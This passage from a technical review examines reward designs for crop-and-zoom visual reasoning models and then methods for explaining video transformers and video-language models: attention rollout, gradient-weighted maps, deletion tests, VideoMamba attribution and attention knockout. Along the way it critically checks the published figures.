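|---|---|---|
| Crops the sign, misreads it, answers wrongly | +1.22 | −0.71 |
| Crops half of the sign, answers wrongly | 0 | −0.71 |
| Crops a lamp post, guesses correctly | −1.22 | +1.41 |

Ordinary GRPO would reward only the box around the lamp post. OPO corrects this, but it still gives full credit to the lucky guess and to any false remark about the lamp post. The reward for the rest of the rollout even favours such guesses, since it gives 0.8 for a correct answer and a further 1.2 if the model zoomed at any point. OPO therefore teaches the model where to look, but not to use what it finds.

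On V\*Bench, the 8B model scored 90.1% with DeepEyes-style training and 92.7% with OPO, a difference of five questions. On the 8K version of HR-Bench, its score rose from 77.8% to 80.8%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only 0.1 points.

An ablation with Qwen3-VL-2B tests separate credit more directly. One version kept the branching but applied the judge's ratings to the whole rollout.

| Qwen3-VL-2B | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
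|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes-style training | 82.7% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Branching, with credit for the whole rollout | 83.8% | 76.5% | 73.8% |
| Branching, with separate credit for the box | 85.9% | 78.4% | 76.4% |

Separate credit adds about two points on each benchmark, a modest but consistent gain, and the two versions differ in little else. The gains most likely come from better boxes, but the tests in *Learning Where to Look* score only final answers, so they don't show whether the crops determined any of those answers.

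### Location, description and use can come apart

The four remedies reward different things.

| Remedy | What it adds to the reward for a correct answer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient and minimal crops | Small crops from which the question can be answered | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| CodeV | Tool outputs that show something relevant | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
| FaithTwI | Answering directly when the model can | A rule based on the group's results |
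| OPO | Boxes with more evidence than their alternatives | Qwen3-VL-Max |

None of them directly rewards an answer for depending on the crop. Peng and colleagues' reward comes closer because it compares the real crop with random patches, much as Visual Evidence Gain does.

Three of the four methods rely on a model to judge whether a crop contains evidence, and Zhao and colleagues' judge agreed only moderately with people on this question. Other judges and instructions may do better. Liu and colleagues and Hou and colleagues tested their models on nearly the same property that they had rewarded, but replaced the training judge with GPT-4o. Using a different judge guards against a model that has learned one judge's quirks, but not against errors that both judges make. FaithTwI's recognition test is also close to its worked examples, although people also labelled a sample and found an accuracy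 of 90.5%.

Location can also be compared without a judge model. Human labelers found the target in 52.4% of Pixel Reasoner's first crops, 66.3% of DeepEyes's, 67.5% of CodeV's and 90.9% of FaithTwI's. By this count, CodeV was hardly better than DeepEyes at locating the target, although their scores from GPT-4o had differed widely. The labels cover only first crops, however, whereas Hou and colleagues counted any crop in a rollout and included only correct answers. The labels also show that location and description don't necessarily improve together. DeepEyes and CodeV find the target about equally often, but one nearly always reports that it is visible and the other usually reports that it isn't.

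We can't tell from attention alone which models use their crops, either. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of attention each model gave to the first crop while writing the text that followed. It was 7.7% for FaithTwI, 6.0% for Pixel Reasoner, 1.1% for CodeV and 0.7% for DeepEyes. They interpreted FaithTwI's higher share as a sign that it relies more on the crop. But CodeV gave its crop almost as little attention as DeepEyes did. When Hou and colleagues altered the crops, CodeV's reasoning still changed in at least 79% of cases, compared with at most 6% for DeepEyes.

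FaithTwI is the model most likely to have improved in all three respects. Its boxes usually contain the target, its text usually agrees with the crop, and it answers more questions correctly with the tool than without. That gain in accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show how many individual answers depend on the crops. The audit by Zhao and colleagues doesn't show this either, because they replaced only the first crop, and FaithTwI could zoom again and recover the real evidence. Replacing every crop with a region that excludes the target, then forcing an answer, would show how many answers depend on the crops.

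## Explaining video transformers from their attention weights

Zhao and colleagues compared four crop-and-zoom models and found that the share of attention a model gave to its crop did not reliably indicate whether the model used the crop. A video transformer that classifies actions is a simpler case. It receives every frame at once, requests no crops and outputs a single label, such as "playing tennis". Researchers have tried for several years to turn its attention weights into heatmaps that show which patches and frames led to the label.

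### Attention across space and time

*Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, a video model built entirely on attention. The model cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a frame of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens and an eight-frame clip becomes 1,568. An additional classification token, which contains no part of the video, collects information from the other tokens, and the classifier uses only its final state.

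In joint space-time attention, each patch attends to every patch in every frame and to the classification token, which takes 1,569 comparisons per patch. With 32 frames it would take 6,273, and Bertasius and colleagues ran out of GPU memory. TimeSformer therefore uses divided attention, which has two steps in every layer:

1. Each patch attends to the patches at the same position in all the frames.
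2. It then attends to the patches in its own frame.

With *N* patches per frame and *F* frames, this takes *N* + *F* + 2 comparisons per patch instead of *NF* + 1. For eight frames of 196 patches each, that is 206 comparisons instead of 1,569.

On Kinetics-400, a benchmark of 400 human actions, divided attention scored 78.0% and joint attention scored 77.4%. A version with no attention between frames still scored 76.9%, so still images are enough to recognise most of these actions. On Something-Something V2, where the classes describe how someone handles an object, divided attention scored 59.5%, joint attention scored 58.5%, and the version with no attention between frames scored 36.6%.

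Dividing attention into a time step and a space step saves a lot of computation but makes heatmaps harder to read. Suppose a ball is in the top left corner of frame 2 but is gone by frame 6, where a player stands at the bottom right. Within a layer, no single weight connects the ball to the player. In the time step, the top left patch of frame 6 receives information about the ball from the top left patch of frame 2. In the space step, the player's patch receives that information from the top left patch of frame 6. A heatmap of the space weights would therefore highlight the top left corner of frame 6, which is empty.

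### Following attention through the layers

The simplest heatmap shows the attention weights that the classification token gives to each patch in the last layer. It ignores how earlier layers mix information from different patches. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which tracks this mixing by multiplying the attention weights of all the layers together.

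Rollout also has to allow for the residual connection, which adds a token's previous state to whatever it collects through attention. A common form, given in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), assumes that half of each token's new state comes from attention and half from its old state:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

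Here *Ā* contains the weights of one layer averaged over its heads, *I* is the identity matrix, and *L* is the number of layers. The classification token's row of *R* is the heatmap.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens: the classification token, a patch showing a ball and a patch showing grass.

| Layer and receiving token | Weight on classification token | Weight on ball | Weight on grass |
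|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, classification token | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, ball | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, grass | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Halving the weights and adding half the identity matrix changes the rows for layer 1 to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0, 0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), and the row for layer 2 to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The scores for the two patches are then

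$$\text{ball: } 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.27$$

$$\text{grass: } 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.25$$

The remaining 0.48 stays with the classification token. In the last layer alone, the grass has three times the weight of the ball. Rollout gives the ball slightly more weight than the grass, because the grass token already contained information from the ball.

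Without the residual connection, the ball would score 0.68 and the grass 0.20. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that each token keeps exactly half of its old state, and a real model has no reason to respect that figure. (*GMAR* (2025) gives the formula as *A* + *I*, without halving. That doubles the scores at every layer but leaves their proportions unchanged.)

Rollout also treats tokens as if they mixed linearly in proportion to the attention weights, as the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) points out. It leaves out the size of the value vectors and all processing between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets rollout as describing how information can spread through attention, not how the model's internal states actually change.

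Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the second power for rollout, so doubling the length of a video makes attention flow take sixteen times as much computation.

### Making the map specific to one label

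Rollout produces the same map for every label. So if a model gives "tennis" a probability of 0.6 and "badminton" 0.3, rollout can't show which patches support one label over the other.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) addressed this in *Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, which also covers models that combine images with text. Their method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the label's score would change if that weight rose slightly. In the form that Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues (2026) use in *SoccerLens*, the calculation for each layer is

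$$\bar{A} = \mathrm{mean}_h\; \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_h} \odot A_h\right), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

where *f* is the score of the chosen label before the softmax, *A<sub>h</sub>* contains the weights of head *h*, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *R* starts as the identity matrix.

Suppose one head gives the racket a weight of 0.2 and the court 0.6. For "tennis", the gradients are 3 and −0.5, so the racket scores 0.6 and the court 0. For "badminton", they are −1 and 0.5, so the racket scores 0 and the court 0.3. The maps differ even though the attention weights are the same.

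The gradient also reflects the value vectors, because raising the weight on a token with a tiny value vector hardly changes the score. This fixes one of the main problems with raw weights. But the gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and removing a patch completely may have a different effect. The ReLU step also discards any evidence against the label.

### STAA: a fast map from the last layer

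Wang and Liu (2024), in *STAA*, an early attempt to explain video transformers in space and time together, went back to raw weights in order to save time. STAA stands for Spatio-Temporal Attention Attribution. It takes only the last layer and averages over the *H* heads:

$$M_{\text{space}}(p,t) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{(h)}_{p,t}, \qquad M_{\text{time}}(t) = \frac{1}{HN}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \alpha^{(h)}_{p,t}$$

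Here α is the attention for patch *p* of frame *t*. A frame's score is thus the average of its patch scores.

The formula for α covers all patches in all frames at once, as in joint attention. Wang and Liu tested STAA on a TimeSformer with 78.0% accuracy, which is the figure for the divided-attention version. That version never calculates joint weights, so the published formulas don't fully explain how Wang and Liu obtained their scores.

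The raw maps flickered from frame to frame and often spread over the whole picture. Wang and Liu therefore set every patch score below a threshold to zero:

$$\theta_t = \mu_t + \lambda\sigma_t$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in frame *t*, and λ is 1 in their experiments. If four patches score 1, 1, 2 and 8, the mean is 3, the standard deviation about 2.9 and the threshold about 5.9, so only the last patch survives. The program then rescales each frame to run from 0 to 1. The top patch looks equally strong in every frame, even in frames that received little attention.

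They compared STAA with two general-purpose methods on 12,000 Kinetics-400 videos. SHAP divides the video into eight segments and measures how much each one contributes on average across different combinations of segments. LIME masks random parts of a frame 1,000 times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

| Method | "Faithfulness" | "Monotonicity" | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
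| SHAP | 0.769 | −0.535 | 5.59 |
| LIME | 0.525 | −0.411 | 46.83 |
| STAA without the threshold | 0.190 | 0.496 | 0.16 |
| STAA with the threshold | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.16 |

STAA took less than 3% of the time SHAP needed, because it uses attention weights that the model has already calculated by the time it produces a label. The claim of a delay below 100 milliseconds is too strong, though, since the measured delay was 100 to 150 milliseconds for a batch of eight frames.

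The faithfulness scores are much less convincing. Wang and Liu masked the 70% of the video that each method rated most important, and calculated

$$1 - \text{average change in the normalized prediction}$$

They interpret a score near 1 as a sign that masking changed the prediction a lot, but the formula as printed gives a score near 1 when masking changes almost nothing.

The score may have jumped from 0.190 to 0.844 because the program masked only patches with scores above zero. The threshold would then have left far fewer patches to mask, so the prediction would have changed less. This explanation fits the printed formula, but the paper doesn't confirm it or rule it out.

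Monotonicity measures whether the label's probability drops further as more of the video disappears. That would usually happen with a random ranking too, and there is no random control. The comparison with LIME is also flawed because LIME was explaining a separate image model that classified single frames.

### Adding time to gradient-weighted relevance

Elsharkawi and colleagues wanted to know whether models that recognise events in football broadcasts look at the right things. They marked visual cues in 200 clips of 30 frames each, covering 13 kinds of event. For a throw-in, a primary cue is the player throwing the ball and a common cue is the referee.

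Their method, Chefer-T, first calculates gradient-weighted relevance within each frame. For every patch position it also keeps a second matrix, *R<sub>p</sub>*, which tracks relevance between frames. The weight of frame *t* is the average of what it contributes to all *T* frames at all *N* positions, and this weight scales the frame's spatial map *H<sub>t</sub>*:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{t'=1}^{T} R_p[t',t], \qquad \hat{H}_t = \mathrm{MinMax}(H_t)\cdot\frac{w_t}{\max_{t'} w_{t'}}$$

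MinMax rescales the frame's values to between 0 and 1, as in STAA. Here the rescaling happens before the frame weight is applied, so a frame with a quarter of the top weight has a maximum brightness of 0.25.

Elsharkawi and colleagues applied Chefer-T to two football models, MatchVision and SoccerMaster. They used the original method for SigLIP, a general model with no attention between frames.

| All cues combined | SigLIP | MatchVision | SoccerMaster |
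|---|---|---|---|
| Correct events | 7.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Share of the map's total score inside the cues | 22.7% | 39.2% | 37.0% |
| Frames whose top pixel is inside a cue | 28.0% | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| Overlap between highlighted frames and frames with cues | 28.7% | 15.3% | 15.4% |

They conclude that the football models rely on irrelevant cues and that specialised training made them worse at locating events in time. The last row is weak evidence for this, because SigLIP has the highest overlap even though it recognises events no better than chance. A map that highlighted every frame would also beat all three models, with an average overlap of about 37%, because 2,209 of the 6,000 frames contain a cue.

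Chefer-T barely improved the overlap in time compared with the original method, which Elsharkawi and colleagues take as a sign that attention between frames carries little useful information. The formula may be partly responsible for the small improvement. Each *R<sub>p</sub>* starts as the identity matrix, so every frame begins with a weight of 1/30, or 0.033. If attention adds 0.010 to one frame and 0.001 to another, a tenfold difference, their final weights are 0.043 and 0.034, which differ by only about a quarter.

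Low overlap with human labels can also mean either that the model used the wrong evidence or that the map failed to show the evidence the model did use. Elsharkawi and colleagues didn't remove any of the highlighted regions, so their results don't show which happened.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes patches from highest to lowest score and records the label's probability after each step. An insertion test starts with all patches removed and restores them in the same order. With a good map, the probability should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

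The table shows an invented example for the label "tennis".

| Share of patches deleted or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, good map | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Insertion, good map | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Deletion, random map | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Insertion, random map | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Researchers summarise each row by the area under its curve. For deletion with the good map, this is

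$$0.25 \times \left(\frac{0.90 + 0.10}{2} + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10\right) = 0.30$$

The insertion area is 0.70, so the gap between insertion and deletion is 0.40. For the random map, both areas are about 0.46 and the gap is zero.

Deletion, like replacing crops, gives the model unfamiliar input. If a program paints the racket's patches grey, the model receives a grey shape in a player's hand. The label's probability may fall because the shape is strange, or stay high because its outline still suggests a racket. Removing the tokens avoids the grey shape but leaves the model with an incomplete sequence.

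*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested its maps both by replacing patches with an average colour and by removing their tokens. One step in the method lowers a patch's score when different parts of the model score it differently. On Kinetics-400, weakening this step improved the results for patches within frames under colour replacement but worsened them under token removal. A small difference between two maps may therefore come from the type of deletion. Large differences are more trustworthy, particularly if they appear with both types.

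### Emoception: gradients combined with rollout

In *Emoception*, Xia, Khan and colleagues (2026) found a large difference of this kind, though with only one type of deletion. They trained ViViT, another video transformer, to predict from game footage whether a player's arousal would rise, fall or stay the same. Each ViViT token covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels across two frames.

Their method calculates, for each layer,

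$$R^{\ell} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\bar{A}^{\ell} \odot \bar{G}^{\ell}\right) + I$$

where *Ā* and *Ḡ* are the attention weights and gradients, each averaged over the heads. It rescales every row of *R* to add up to 1 and multiplies the layers together, as in rollout. The classification token's row then gives a score for every token.

Averaging over the heads before multiplying weights by gradients can lose information. Suppose two heads give a patch weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with gradients of +1 and −1. The average gradient is zero, so the patch scores zero in that layer. The rule used in *SoccerLens* multiplies first and would give the patch 0.4.

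Xia and colleagues tested the maps by setting tokens to zero before the first attention layer. They ran a deletion test and a preservation test. The preservation test deletes the lowest-scoring tokens first, which makes it an insertion test in reverse. The table shows the areas, as percentages, for one racing game.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Preservation (higher is better) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
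| Rollout | 47.0 | 86.9 | 39.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.5 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Grad-SAM | 49.8 | 84.7 | 34.9 |
| Xia and colleagues' method | 24.0 | 93.9 | 69.9 |

Grad-CAM and Grad-SAM both use gradients, but neither did clearly better than rollout, which suggests that the improvement comes from combining gradients with multiplication across layers. Xia and colleagues didn't include a random map, but a random order would give a gap of about zero, so even rollout contains a lot of information about what this model uses.

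They report that their method also came first in the other eight games. They left out the original version of Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method because it ran out of memory. They also didn't test the simpler version from *SoccerLens*, the most natural comparison.

### A video model without attention weights

Trędowicz and colleagues' method, also called READ, explains VideoMamba, which has no attention weights. VideoMamba processes tokens in sequence and keeps a running state. At each step, part of the state fades and the new token adds to it. The model scans the video in two directions, and in one of them the classification token comes last, so by then the state contains traces of every patch.

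For a given video the rates of fading are fixed, so READ can split the final state into one contribution per token. Suppose three tokens add 4, 2 and 3 to the state, and half of it fades at each step. The final state is

$$4 \times 0.25 + 2 \times 0.5 + 3 = 5$$

The contributions are 1, 1 and 3. READ then estimates how much each one raises or lowers the chosen label's score. The split is exact within a layer, but the effect on the final score is approximate because later layers transform the result.

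Explaining VideoMamba with READ involves much of the same work as explaining a transformer from its attention weights. Both methods have to trace information from each patch to the place where the classifier reads it, estimate its effect on one label, and account for earlier mixing between patches. VideoMamba blends neighbouring patches before each scan, so READ has to return some of the credit to the patches where the information originated.

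Another experiment suggests why tracing how information moves through a model isn't enough to explain its prediction. Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through VideoMamba while replacing some of the model's internal values with those from a second clip. When they replaced the values of the gates that scale each layer's output, the model predicted the second clip's label in about 90% of 80 pairs. When they replaced the values that control how information moves along the sequence, it did so in at most 2% of pairs. Attention weights also describe how information moves, so they too could miss whatever decides the label, although this experiment tested only VideoMamba.

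A model's design can also distort the maps used to explain it. VideoMamba's backward scan reaches the first frame just before the classification token, so information from that frame has faded least when the scan reaches the token. With the mid-sized model on Kinetics-400, the gradient-based method Layer-CAM gave the first frame the top score in 86.7% of clips. MambaLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the layers, did so in 67.0% of clips, and READ did so in 28.0%. The rate expected by chance is 6.2%.

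Trędowicz and colleagues used clips of pure noise to confirm that the content of the videos wasn't responsible for the trend. With the model trained on Something-Something V2, MambaLRP's scores still fell steadily from the first frame to the last, while READ's had almost no trend. The same check would be useful for any video transformer, since a pattern that appears in noise can't be evidence about the video.

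The next table gives the gap between insertion and deletion on Kinetics-400.

| Method | Ranking whole frames | Ranking all patches in the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | −0.024 | −0.029 |
| Map that always marks the centre | −0.010 | 0.053 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.049 | 0.258 |
| MambaLRP | 0.139 | 0.547 |
| READ | 0.144 | 0.452 |

READ is about as good as MambaLRP at ranking frames but clearly worse at ranking patches. Its main advantage is that it can use much less memory. On the largest model, a version of READ that processes one layer at a time needs an extra 0.06 GB, compared with 7.01 GB for a fast version of MambaLRP.

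The map that always marks the centre did badly here but well on a test of overlap with human labels. On Something-Something V2, its highest-scoring point fell inside a labelled hand or object in 70% of frames, compared with 66% for Layer-CAM. People tend to centre what they are filming, so a map can match human labels without containing any information about the model.

### Naming concepts instead of marking patches

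A heatmap that marks a tennis ball doesn't show whether the model used its colour, its shape or its movement. Kowal and colleagues (2024) try to answer that kind of question in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*. Their method, Video Transformer Concept Discovery, works on a whole collection of videos:

1. It divides each video into regions of space and time in which the model's internal features are similar.
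2. It groups similar regions from different videos. Each group is a candidate concept.
3. It masks random sets of concepts inside the model many times, to estimate how much each one affects performance.

A person then looks at examples from each group and names the group. If a group contains balls in flight from many videos but no balls lying on the ground, the model probably represents movement as well as shape. Kowal and colleagues also found that some concepts recur in models trained for different tasks.

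The masking step is an intervention, so it gives better evidence of importance than attention weights alone. But the concept names are only plausible interpretations, and a concept that matters across a whole collection may not have affected a particular answer. Xia and colleagues decided against concept discovery because they needed to locate brief cues in individual clips.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

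All the attention-based maps rely on the assumption that the weights reveal something about why a model gave its answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied text classifiers with a single attention layer and altered the weights while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one test they shuffled the weights at random. In another they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but produced nearly the same output, and they often found them. For example, a classifier might label a film review negative with most of its attention on "terrible", and still do so when most of its attention is moved to "the".

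Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that nobody had trained a model to produce those altered weights. A model learns its attention together with its other parameters, so changing the weights by hand for one input shows little about how the model normally works. They instead trained complete models to give similar outputs with different attention, and found that this was harder on some datasets than on others. They also passed the original weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately, and it performed better with them than with weights from the models trained to differ. They argued that a second possible explanation doesn't prove the first one wrong.

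Suppose a heatmap for "playing tennis" marks the racket. To apply Jain and Wallace's argument, we could move that attention to the court and run the model again. If the label and its probability stay the same, the answer didn't need the attention the map shows. Attention knockout, a related experiment, blocks chosen connections. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret in a deep video transformer than in a model with a single attention layer, because the court's tokens may already contain information about the racket, just as the grass token contained information about the ball.

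On Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, the racket may still be part of how this model reached its answer, even if another model could give the same answer with a different map. They also recommend first checking whether learned attention helps with the task at all, and they found datasets where equal weights did just as well. Bertasius and colleagues' results provide a similar check for video. Attention between frames added only 1.1 points to TimeSformer's accuracy on Kinetics-400, the benchmark on which Wang and Liu tested STAA, so a heatmap over time has little to explain there. It added 22.9 points on Something-Something V2, so that benchmark is a much better test of whether a map finds the right frames.

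## Blocking attention inside video-language models

In 2023, Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout, a method that blocks chosen connections between tokens in text-only language models. Several teams have since applied it to models that answer questions about videos.

These models usually arrange their input as a sequence, with the frames in order, then the question, then the answer position, where the model produces the first token of its answer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so information from a frame can reach the answer position directly, or through later frames or the words of the question.

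### How a knockout works

1. Choose the target tokens, which will lose access to something, and the source tokens they will lose access to.
2. Choose the layers in which to cut the connection.
3. In those layers, set the attention scores between targets and sources to minus infinity before the softmax.
4. Run the model again and compare the probability of its original answer, or its accuracy over many questions.

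If *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the score that token *i* gives to token *j*, the new weight is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + m_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + m_{ik})}$$

where *m<sub>ij</sub>* is −∞ for a blocked pair and 0 for any other. The exponential of −∞ is 0, so the blocked weight disappears and the remaining weights grow until they add up to 1 again.

Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens: a frame in which a ball rolls left, the question word "direction", and the answer position. In both layers, the question word's attention scores are 2 for the frame and 1 for itself, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The answer position's scores are 0 for the frame, 2 for the question word and 1 for itself, which gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

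Suppose that the frame starts with one unit of information about the ball and the other tokens with none, and that each layer simply mixes the tokens according to these weights. After the first layer, the question word has 0.73 units and the answer position 0.09. After the second, the answer position has

$$0.09 \times 1 + 0.67 \times 0.73 + 0.24 \times 0.09 = 0.60$$

The next table shows what happens when we cut one connection in both layers.

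| Connection cut | Information at the answer position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Answer position to frame | 0.53 |
| Question word to frame | 0.11 |
| Answer position to question word | 0.47 |

The answer position gives the frame only 9% of its attention, and blocking that connection has little effect. But most of the information the answer position receives about the ball comes from the frame through the question word. In the last row, blocking its attention to the question word closes this main route, but the softmax then raises the frame's weight from 0.09 to 0.27, so more information arrives directly. Blocking one connection therefore also changes the weights of the remaining ones.

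### From frames to question words to answer

In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) used knockouts to trace this route in real models. Their main model was LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image model that they trained further on video. It received eight frames of 144 tokens each. The questions came from five tasks in TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark designed so that a still scene isn't enough to answer them. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly.

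Cutting a connection in a single layer had little effect, because the information could get through in the layers around it. Most tests therefore cut the connection in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Other tests measured the overall effect on accuracy by stopping every frame from attending to earlier frames in either the first or the second half of the model's 32 layers.

| Task | Correct answers lost, first half | Correct answers lost, second half |
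|---|---|---|
| Tell an action from its opposite | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Say which action came first | 20.2% | 0.7% |
| Give the order of two scenes | 18.0% | 0.8% |
| Say which way an object moves | 44.8% | 1.7% |
| Count moving objects | 60.8% | 1.2% |

Frames evidently exchange the important information in the first half. The same kind of cut had little effect on most tasks in the original image model, so the dependence came from training on video. The losses aren't directly comparable across tasks, though, because a model that guessed would lose about half of its correct answers on the first three tasks, which offer two options, and about three quarters on the last two, whose examples offer four.

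Information then moves from the frames to the question and from the question to the answer position. The table shows this for a larger version of the model (13 billion parameters, 40 layers) on the task about opposite actions. Each figure is the average change in the answer's probability relative to its normal value.

| Layers | Question can't attend to video | Answer position can't attend to question |
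|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | −1.2% | −1.8% |
| 6–10 | −16.7% | −2.0% |
| 11–15 | −29.1% | −4.6% |
| 16–20 | −9.2% | −21.7% |
| 21–25 | −0.3% | −28.4% |
| 26–30 | −0.2% | −5.7% |

By layer 21, almost all the necessary information from the video has reached the question tokens, while the answer position still depends heavily on those tokens. Kim and colleagues found a similar sequence in Mini-InternVL-4B and VideoLLaMA3-7B, though the exact layers differed.

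Most of the information that reached the answer position came from the words of the correct option, such as "take off jacket". In the action and scene tasks, information mainly flowed to those words directly from the video. In the direction and counting tasks, it first reached the part of the question that named the object and then passed to the option.

Kim and colleagues found that information took much the same route, from video to question to answer, when the model answered wrongly, but the mistake had usually started earlier. In some cases, cutting the connections between frames made the wrong answer less likely, so the model had combined information from the frames badly. In others, it made the wrong answer more likely, which suggests that the model was relying on the static scene. Finding that information follows the usual route therefore doesn't show that the model understood the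 video.

### How much attention a model can lose

Kim and colleagues then kept only the connections that had mattered in these tests and cut the rest. As a control, they cut the same number at random.

| Model | Connections kept | TVBench, all connections | Selected connections | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 42% | 51.5% | 51.2% | 40.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 44% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 41.5% |
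| Mini-InternVL-4B | 40% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 41.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58% | 55.2% | 57.2% | 22.2% |

(The paper reports 37% for the 13B model, but its counts of 14.3 million out of 32.2 million connections give 44%.) On TOMATO, another benchmark of reasoning about time, accuracy changed by at most one point. The researchers had chosen the layers using only the task about opposite actions, so it is encouraging that the choice worked elsewhere.

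The random control is a weak comparison because VideoLLaMA3 scored 22.2% with random cuts, less than guessing would give on any of the five tasks above. The cuts may have stopped it from answering properly. Cutting connections between frames in the second half of the layers did no harm, which is more convincing evidence because the same type of connection proved essential in the first half.

None of the selected connections runs from the answer position to the video. All four models could therefore answer these questions about as well as before without attending directly from the answer position to any frame.

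### When frames need to exchange information

Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, reached a different conclusion about attention between frames. They gave 32 frames to each of four models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on Video-MME, MVBench and EgoSchema, a set of three-minute first-person videos. They cut three kinds of attention separately:

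- temporal attention, between tokens in different frames
- spatial attention, between tokens in the same frame
- language-to-video attention, from text tokens to frames

Blocking either temporal or spatial attention in every layer hardly lowered accuracy. Blocking language-to-video attention in every layer reduced accuracy to between about 48% and 70% of its normal level. No information from the video could then reach the answer, so the remaining accuracy came from guessing and from the wording of the questions.

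Gou and colleagues conclude that these models rely mainly on text tokens to retrieve information from the video, and much less on attention among the frames. That fits their benchmarks, but Kim and colleagues' results show that it isn't true of every question. In their test on Video-MME, cutting the connections between frames clearly hurt performance on questions about actions but had a much smaller average effect on questions about spatial details. The most likely explanation for the difference is that many of the questions Gou and colleagues used don't require the model to combine frames.

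This explanation fits MVBench less well, since its tasks are supposed to depend on time. Some of its questions may still be answerable from one frame. With 32 frames available, the model may also be able to compare frames through the question's words, without first passing information between the frames. Testing both teams' cuts on the same model and questions would help settle this.

The two teams agree about when information passes from the video to the text. In Gou and colleagues' models, cutting the text off from the video after the first 60% of the layers had little or no effect. Gou and colleagues used this finding to save computation in two of the models by removing the video tokens after layer 18 and cutting temporal attention in the first eight layers. These changes reduced attention computation to 37.1% of the original and lowered accuracy by 0 to 2.4 points across the three benchmarks.

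### What the answer position needs

In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how blocking the answer position's attention to its input affects the answer. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on TempCompass, a benchmark that covers topics such as speed, direction and the order of events. They sampled eight frames, which the model merged into four, and blocked attention in five layers at a time. Blocking attention to the video had almost no effect at any depth, but blocking attention to the question lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 40 percentage points on two of the four question types.

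The second result alone doesn't show that the question's words contain visual information, because a model that can't read the options can't choose between them. Shi and colleagues got better evidence by leaving the question readable but blocking its words from attending to the video. The correct answer's probability fell most when they did this around layer 15, dropping by more than 10 points on one question type. Blocking attention between frames had its largest effect earlier, around layer 10.

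The strongest evidence for the indirect route comes from Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*. They showed a model a video with two descriptions in Italian, a correct caption and a "foil" with one detail changed. In one pair, the caption says a girl is upset because of a cockroach, and the foil gives a loud noise as the cause. The 4,800 pairs are divided equally among spatial, causal and temporal details. The researchers calculated how likely the model was to respond with each full sentence, and counted the answer as correct if the caption was more likely.

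The tests cut connections in all layers at once. In one, the prompt, which contained the instruction and both descriptions, couldn't attend to the video, but the response could. In another, only the response was blocked from attending to the video.

| Model and type of detail | Accuracy with video | Accuracy without video | Change when the prompt loses access (points) | Change when the response loses access (points) |
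|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, spatial | 67% | 54% | −11.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, causal | 81% | 62% | −15.5 | +0.3 |
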